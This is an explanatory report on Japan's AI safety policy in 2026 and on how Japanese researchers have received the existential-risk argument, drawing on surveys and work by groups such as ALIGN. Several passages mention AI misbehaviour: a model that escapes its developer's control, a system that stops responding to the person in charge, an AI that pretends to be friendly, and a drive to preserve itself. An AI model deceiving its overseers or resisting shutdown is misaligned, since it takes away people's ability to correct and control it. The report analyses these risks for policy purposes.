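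J-AISI will need more people to do it. Takaichi has told two ministers to aim for 200 staff, the size of the British institute, according to *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a Japanese Cabinet Office paper on how to respond to proposals from the ruling party. The party suggested increasing staff from 30 to 60 first, with every ministry lending people. It also wanted J-AISI to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants earn, which would remove one of the obstacles J-AISI had complained about.

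Even with more staff, J-AISI will still depend on the goodwill of developers, many of them American, for access to their models, because neither the plan nor the law gives it a right to that access.

The Cabinet left room to change this. The Act already contained a general clause requiring the government to review the law and take any measures it finds necessary. In July the government went further and promised to review its AI rules, including the Act itself, "proactively and continuously", because frontier AI was making the risks more complex and serious. It did not commit to an amendment or mention penalties, but the law had been fully in force for less than a year, and few governments reconsider a new law that soon.

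### What the plan leaves out

Neither the July plan nor the December plan contains the terms "loss of control" or "extinction", but several passages in the July plan come close.

One is the "control functions" that developers should build into their models. These could include a way to stop a system that misbehaves, but the text does not describe them. The only other mention of AI control functions is in an item about disinformation, where the examples are digital watermarks and tools for checking whether content is authentic.

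A footnote on human responsibility for decisions lists three arrangements under discussion. People can take part directly in a task ("human in the loop"), design and monitor the process while AI carries it out ("human on the loop"), or keep the initiative and use AI as a tool ("human in the lead"). All three depend on the person being able to intervene successfully, but the footnote does not address what happens if the system no longer responds to the person in charge.

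The plan also mentions chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive terrorism once. Such terrorism could kill a great many people, but it is misuse, and the police are mainly responsible for responding to it. The plan treats even autonomous cyberattacks mostly as misuse, since its specific measures concern attackers who "maliciously use AI". However, its general description of these attacks is loose enough to include an agent that hacks another system without anyone telling it to, which would be a case of lost control.

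Perhaps the most revealing phrase is "AI creating AI", which the document lists among recent advances, next to better reasoning and the ability to process images and sound. The Hiroshima code of 2023, which Japan had steered through the G7, listed models that train other models as a risk. The two documents don't contradict each other, since coding tools that help engineers build AI are a long way from a model that improves itself unsupervised, but one presents as progress a development that the other treats as a risk.

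The English version is a provisional translation, so the Japanese text could use an expression closer to "loss of control" where one of these phrases appears. These omissions are still better evidence of official thinking than those in the Hiroshima code, because the Japanese government wrote the plan alone.

### The prime minister's wording in 2026

Takaichi's own statements changed more than the plans did. On 19 February she sent a video message to an AI summit in India. She named "trustworthiness" as the key to AI innovation, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). She also spoke of minimising risks, but as one feature of an AI ecosystem that countries could share (*Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In March she told the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group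 that she had made AI a cornerstone of her growth strategy.

She was more specific after the alarm over Mythos in May. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June, she spoke of the "serious risks posed by frontier AI" as well as its opportunities, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). Her examples were attacks on finance, telecommunications and electricity. She also called for AI development that protects children.

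On 9 November, Takaichi spoke by video link at a meeting hosted by the French government. She described cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges that cutting-edge AI is creating, as reported in Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She said the effects cross borders and so require international cooperation.

This goes beyond either basic plan, so a description of Japan's position based only on the plans would miss it. It is unclear how far beyond, because Jiji paraphrased her in English and reported neither what she meant by the phrase nor any mention of extinction. Days earlier, she had announced an emergency package against a wave of cyberattacks (CNA, *Japan launches emergency cybersecurity package after wave of attacks*, 2026), which helps explain why she was thinking about security. The meeting's declaration already included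 "loss of control", so she may have been following her hosts' language. But controllability was among the principles she took to the G7 ministers in 2016, so the idea was not new to her.

### The Paris declaration

The declaration covers much that the July plan omits. The English text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments and companies to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework is to cover misuse, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so it can do harm even if nobody misuses it.

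The companies also promise mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This promise covers only operations the developer controls, so it does not protect against a model that has escaped. J-AISI's ten perspectives on safety had not included a test of such mechanisms. Governments and companies also agreed that sharing information about serious "AI control incidents" is valuable, and policy makers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

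Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. The complaint is particularly relevant to Japan, where companies have little to comply with because standards are voluntary and the authorities have no power to inspect. To give the commitment effect, Japan would probably have to use the review of the AI Promotion Act that it promised in July.

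Reports conflict on whether Japan signed. Canada published the declaration on 9 November, and Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* listed the governments on it as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Japan was not on the list, although the Tokyo company Sakana AI was among the businesses. Two days later, Ziegler (2026) wrote in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi had not signed.

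Japan very probably did sign the declaration. The Dutch government's list of 10 November includes Japan, along with Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and gives 9 November as the date of signing. That list may be imperfect, since it leaves out Sakana AI, but it is an official record from a government that signed, and it is later than Canada's. Canada had said that the declaration was open to new signatories and that it would update the text, so an early list could easily be incomplete. Ziegler may have relied on Canada's list.

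Takaichi also repeated at the Paris meeting that Japan wants to host its own AI summit. She had first told officials to work on one in December 2025, and the July plan made hosting one government policy. On 9 November she still promised it only "at an early date".

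## How Japanese AI researchers have received the existential-risk argument

In June 2024, a Japanese researcher complained in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* that the long-term risks of AI had received "relatively little attention" in the country (Takahashi, 2024). He also wrote that Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Takaichi named one such risk, loss of control, as a security challenge more than two years later, in November 2026.

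Koichi Takahashi, who works on AI for science at Keio University and the research institute RIKEN, is well placed to judge because he advised the communications ministry on its draft guidelines of 2017. But he gave no figures, and he chairs a non-profit that aims to close the gap he described. His remark is also about attention rather than belief, since a researcher who thinks AI might cause human extinction may still work only on medical imaging.

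### What surveys show about Japan

No survey appears to report Japanese AI researchers' views on extinction separately. In the nearest Japanese study, *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) sent questionnaires in December 2015 and February 2016 to find out how far AI researchers, policymakers, science fiction writers, members of the public and others would entrust particular tasks to AI. Respondents were relatively positive about AI in driving, disaster prevention and military activities. For decisions about their own lives, they tended to want people to take the lead and use AI as a tool.

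These answers show how much control people would hand over for each task, but not whether anyone feared a system taking control that nobody gave it.

International surveys do not report Japanese researchers' views separately. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, compares China with the United States, and Asia with Europe and North America, so any Japanese answers are included in the Asian total. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey to ask directly about extinction, also gives no separate Japanese results. It questioned 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

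The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), gives results by region. Among researchers who had studied in Asia, the median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10%. The median was 5% for both Europe and North America. This is evidence against the view that Asian researchers in general are unmoved by the argument.

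The gap between Asian and North American researchers is weak evidence about Japan, though. Researchers who studied in China and India probably make up much of the Asian group, and a Japanese researcher with an American degree would count as North American. The gap also disappears on a related question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better than people, where both groups gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome.

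### Why signatures prove little

A low number of Japanese signatories on public statements about AI would be weak evidence of Japanese researchers' views unless we also knew how many of them the organisers had approached, and in which language. This applies to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the 2025 statement on superintelligence and the 2026 "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

Organisers tend to start with people they know. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the 2023 statement. By June 2024 its founder, Dan Hendrycks, was an external adviser to Takahashi's group, so a later statement could collect more Japanese names just because the organisers knew whom to ask. Translation also makes language less of an obstacle. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Japanese* (2017) translated an earlier letter on research priorities.

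The statements also call for different things. The 2023 statement calls for treating the risk of extinction as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and a researcher could support that while thinking extinction unlikely. The 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which even a researcher who takes the risk seriously could reject as unworkable. A high count of Japanese signatories would therefore be somewhat more informative than a low one, but neither would show what most Japanese researchers think.

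### Where extinction ranks among researchers' worries

Japanese researchers would not be unusual if few of them put extinction first among their worries about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London, which invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers to it and sorted them by hand, giving each up to three labels.

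| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Other misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The team reports no figure for Japan. Of the respondents who gave their country of work, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The questionnaire was only in English, which may have discouraged some Japanese researchers from responding.

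An open-ended question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but it records only what they mention first. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone might still answer "misinformation" because misinformation is already happening.

The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Together, the two labels account for at most 7.4%, about the same share as jobs, and possibly less because some answers could carry both labels.

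Researchers' answers are much more alarming when they are asked for probabilities. About half of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. The median was 5% when the question was about "future AI advances" in general, but 10% in a second group that was asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The figures are better read as a sign that many researchers do not dismiss the danger than as an estimate of its size.

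Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main international AI society, declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because nobody had specified how AI would kill everyone. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers whether they see an existential risk.

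Her organisation also answered the charge that unworried people had dropped out partway. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that 95% of participants finished the survey, and that the median would still be 5% if everyone who left had been the least concerned. This does not cover people who, like Dietterich, never started, and only 15% of those invited responded. The London team's response rate was even lower, at 7.6%, so its survey is no less open to the same objection.

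The two surveys are compatible, because a typical researcher may see a small but real chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else. If Japanese researchers do the same, that isn't distinctively Japanese. Takahashi's other complaint, that few people in Japan work on alignment, could still be right. He was comparing Japan with the United States, Britain and Canada, where organisations devoted to AI safety were multiplying.

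### What individual researchers have written

The line about mad scientists that Yutaka Matsuo quoted in 2017 is about the character of researchers. It leaves open whether he thinks an advanced system could escape their control, so it doesn't establish that he was a sceptic. He had probably met the existential-risk argument by then through the ministry's study group, but neither he nor JSAI accepted or rejected it in their texts from those years.

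Experts outside Japan have spelled out the sceptical case. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a tool without goals of its own, people can turn it off if it behaves badly, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, advanced AI is an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, so some evidently held both views. The sample was small, and Field recruited some of it from a safety fellowship.

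Arisa Ema's work starts from how people use AI now. In an English article on the survey research, *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), she and her colleagues argue that researchers should involve the public and other interested groups from the early stages. Involving them helps with questions such as whether a nursing home should use a robot, which residents and staff can answer better than engineers, but it helps less in finding out whether a future system would resist being switched off. Ema's choice of subject shows what she thought worth studying in 2016 and does not commit her to any view on human extinction.

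Takahashi argues that Japan should discuss a wider range of AI risks. He says it has concentrated on the immediate risks of current AI, such as bias, copyright, privacy and false statements, while people abroad worry about autonomous weapons, biological and cyber attacks, state surveillance and uncontrollable AI. Most of the latter risks involve people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. He calls Japan's small presence in alignment research a "missed opportunity", because the country has many researchers and is the only Asian member of the G7.

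### The AI Alignment Network

Takahashi's non-profit is the AI Alignment Network, or ALIGN. Ryota Kanai, who runs the AI and neuroscience company Araya, co-founded it. Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, who also chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, is one of its directors. Takahashi said ALIGN was established in September 2024, but it was already holding webinars and study groups that June, perhaps ahead of a formal launch.

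ALIGN was small. About 100 people were active in its online workspace, volunteers contributed research, and the only named staff member held the post provisionally. It wanted to make alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. In July 2024 it planned to launch an introductory course on alignment, which Takahashi described as the first in Japanese.

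ALIGN also held a "Superintelligence Future Scenario Contest" with JSAI, Japan's main academic society for AI. JSAI's involvement is some evidence that the country's AI establishment doesn't consider the subject disreputable. But people can enter a contest about superintelligence without thinking it is dangerous, or even likely.

Most definitions of alignment concern a developer, a user and a model. ALIGN also asks how a whole society of people and AI systems, including systems far more capable than today's, could live in harmony. In one project, Yamakawa and Yusuke Hayashi, another director, study whether humans, ordinary AI and superintelligent AI could coexist in a stable arrangement, and under what conditions. Yamakawa, Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto have also proposed a field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, the study of how humanity could live alongside AI after the singularity.

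The stability project suggests that researchers who speak of "symbiosis" are not complacent, though the word may sound that way to a reader who expects extinction. They would not need to look for the conditions of peaceful coexistence if they took it for granted.

Shoka Kadoi, a Japanese participant in an online forum about AI risk, described ALIGN's launch symposium. Representatives of J-AISI and the AI Governance Association, an industry body, attended and said they wanted to work with ALIGN. Kadoi called this welcome news for "humanity's survival". There is no sign that ALIGN influenced Takaichi's choice of words in November 2026.

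### Machines as colleagues

Some Japanese thinkers go beyond coexistence and propose a partnership with AI. A column in The Japan Times contrasts the "Terminator" view of AI, in which robots kill everyone, with one in which machines become valued colleagues. It describes a Japanese technology researcher who believes the world's approach to AI safety depends on reframing the work around such a partnership.

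Researchers who want AI as a colleague already see it as an agent, because a colleague has aims and makes decisions. They agree on this with the worried experts in Field's survey and disagree with those who call AI a tool. They differ from the worried experts over the remedy: they hope for good relations with AI, which is easy to mistake for scepticism about the risk, while the others want firmer control.

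Good relations between human colleagues depend on conditions that may not hold for AI, which weakens the argument. Colleagues have roughly equal abilities, and an employer can dismiss one who behaves badly. A much more capable system might not need its human partners, and it could pretend to be friendly. The proposal would be stronger if it included a way to check whether a system is a good colleague before anyone relies on it. JSAI's Article 9, which made AI's membership of society conditional on its behaviour, also lacked such a check.

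### Why uptake might be low

The most popular explanation is that Japanese people grew up with friendly robots in fiction. Kadoi gives this some support, writing that participants in Japanese discussions seem to expect an affinity with AI and robots, as in some science fiction animation. Kadoi also links a personal interest in coexistence to Japan's animist and polytheist background. But Kadoi worries about human survival too, so this outlook evidently does not prevent the worry.

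Surveys show that the Japanese public is uneasy about AI, contrary to the idea that the robots of fiction have made Japan comfortable with it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) draws on a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos of over 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. The Japanese respondents were strikingly pessimistic, much like people in several Western countries and unlike those in China. Japanese respondents had been even more pessimistic in 2022.

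The foundation suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and little experience of using AI. According to OECD figures it cites, about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30–55% in other countries. Pessimism may also discourage people from trying AI. In a 2023 poll, nearly 70% of respondents wanted regulation of AI development.

These worries are mostly about jobs, privacy, copyright and unreliable answers, and rarely about extinction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a separate 2022 survey of the Japanese public, which found notably high anxiety about AI in weapons. These findings don't show what researchers think, and people can be fond of fictional robots while distrusting AI companies. But the robot explanation rests mainly on the assumption that the Japanese are unusually relaxed about AI, which these findings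 contradict.

Language is a better explanation, though it partly explains how little of the Japanese debate foreigners see. ALIGN's members talk mainly in Japanese. Kadoi used a translation program to write to the English-speaking forum and asked its readers to translate Japanese work in return. Language also affects who learns of the argument. Field found that the experts least familiar with ideas from safety research were the least concerned. Of all his respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as their own survival. Lack of concern may also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who are not worried have little reason to read about the subject. Still, Japan had no introductory course in Japanese until 2024, so fewer of its researchers probably knew the argument well enough to accept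 or reject it.

Japan also has few companies that build frontier models, and such companies employ safety researchers. This can only be part of the explanation, because Takahashi noted that many safety organisations abroad are independent non-profits. Non-profits depend more on donors than on nearby AI laboratories, and ALIGN's reliance on volunteers suggests that money was short. Government policy may have made this worse. The basic plans present AI primarily as a remedy for economic problems, so researchers seeking public funds have good reason to propose work that is useful to industry. This effect is plausible, but confirming it would require a study of actual grants.

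Some people in Tokyo's AI safety circles attribute the existential-risk argument's poor reception to a distaste for abstract argument. They think a Japanese audience will not act on a small probability of a very specific disaster, but will listen to a concrete account of how AI could disrupt society. Giving a concrete account may be good advice, but the distaste for abstraction is not unique to Japan. Van Erven, in Amsterdam, also complained that the argument was too abstract. Japanese experts have also considered speculative scenarios. In 2016, a ministry's experts worked through what to do if abandoned robots banded together and demanded political rights.
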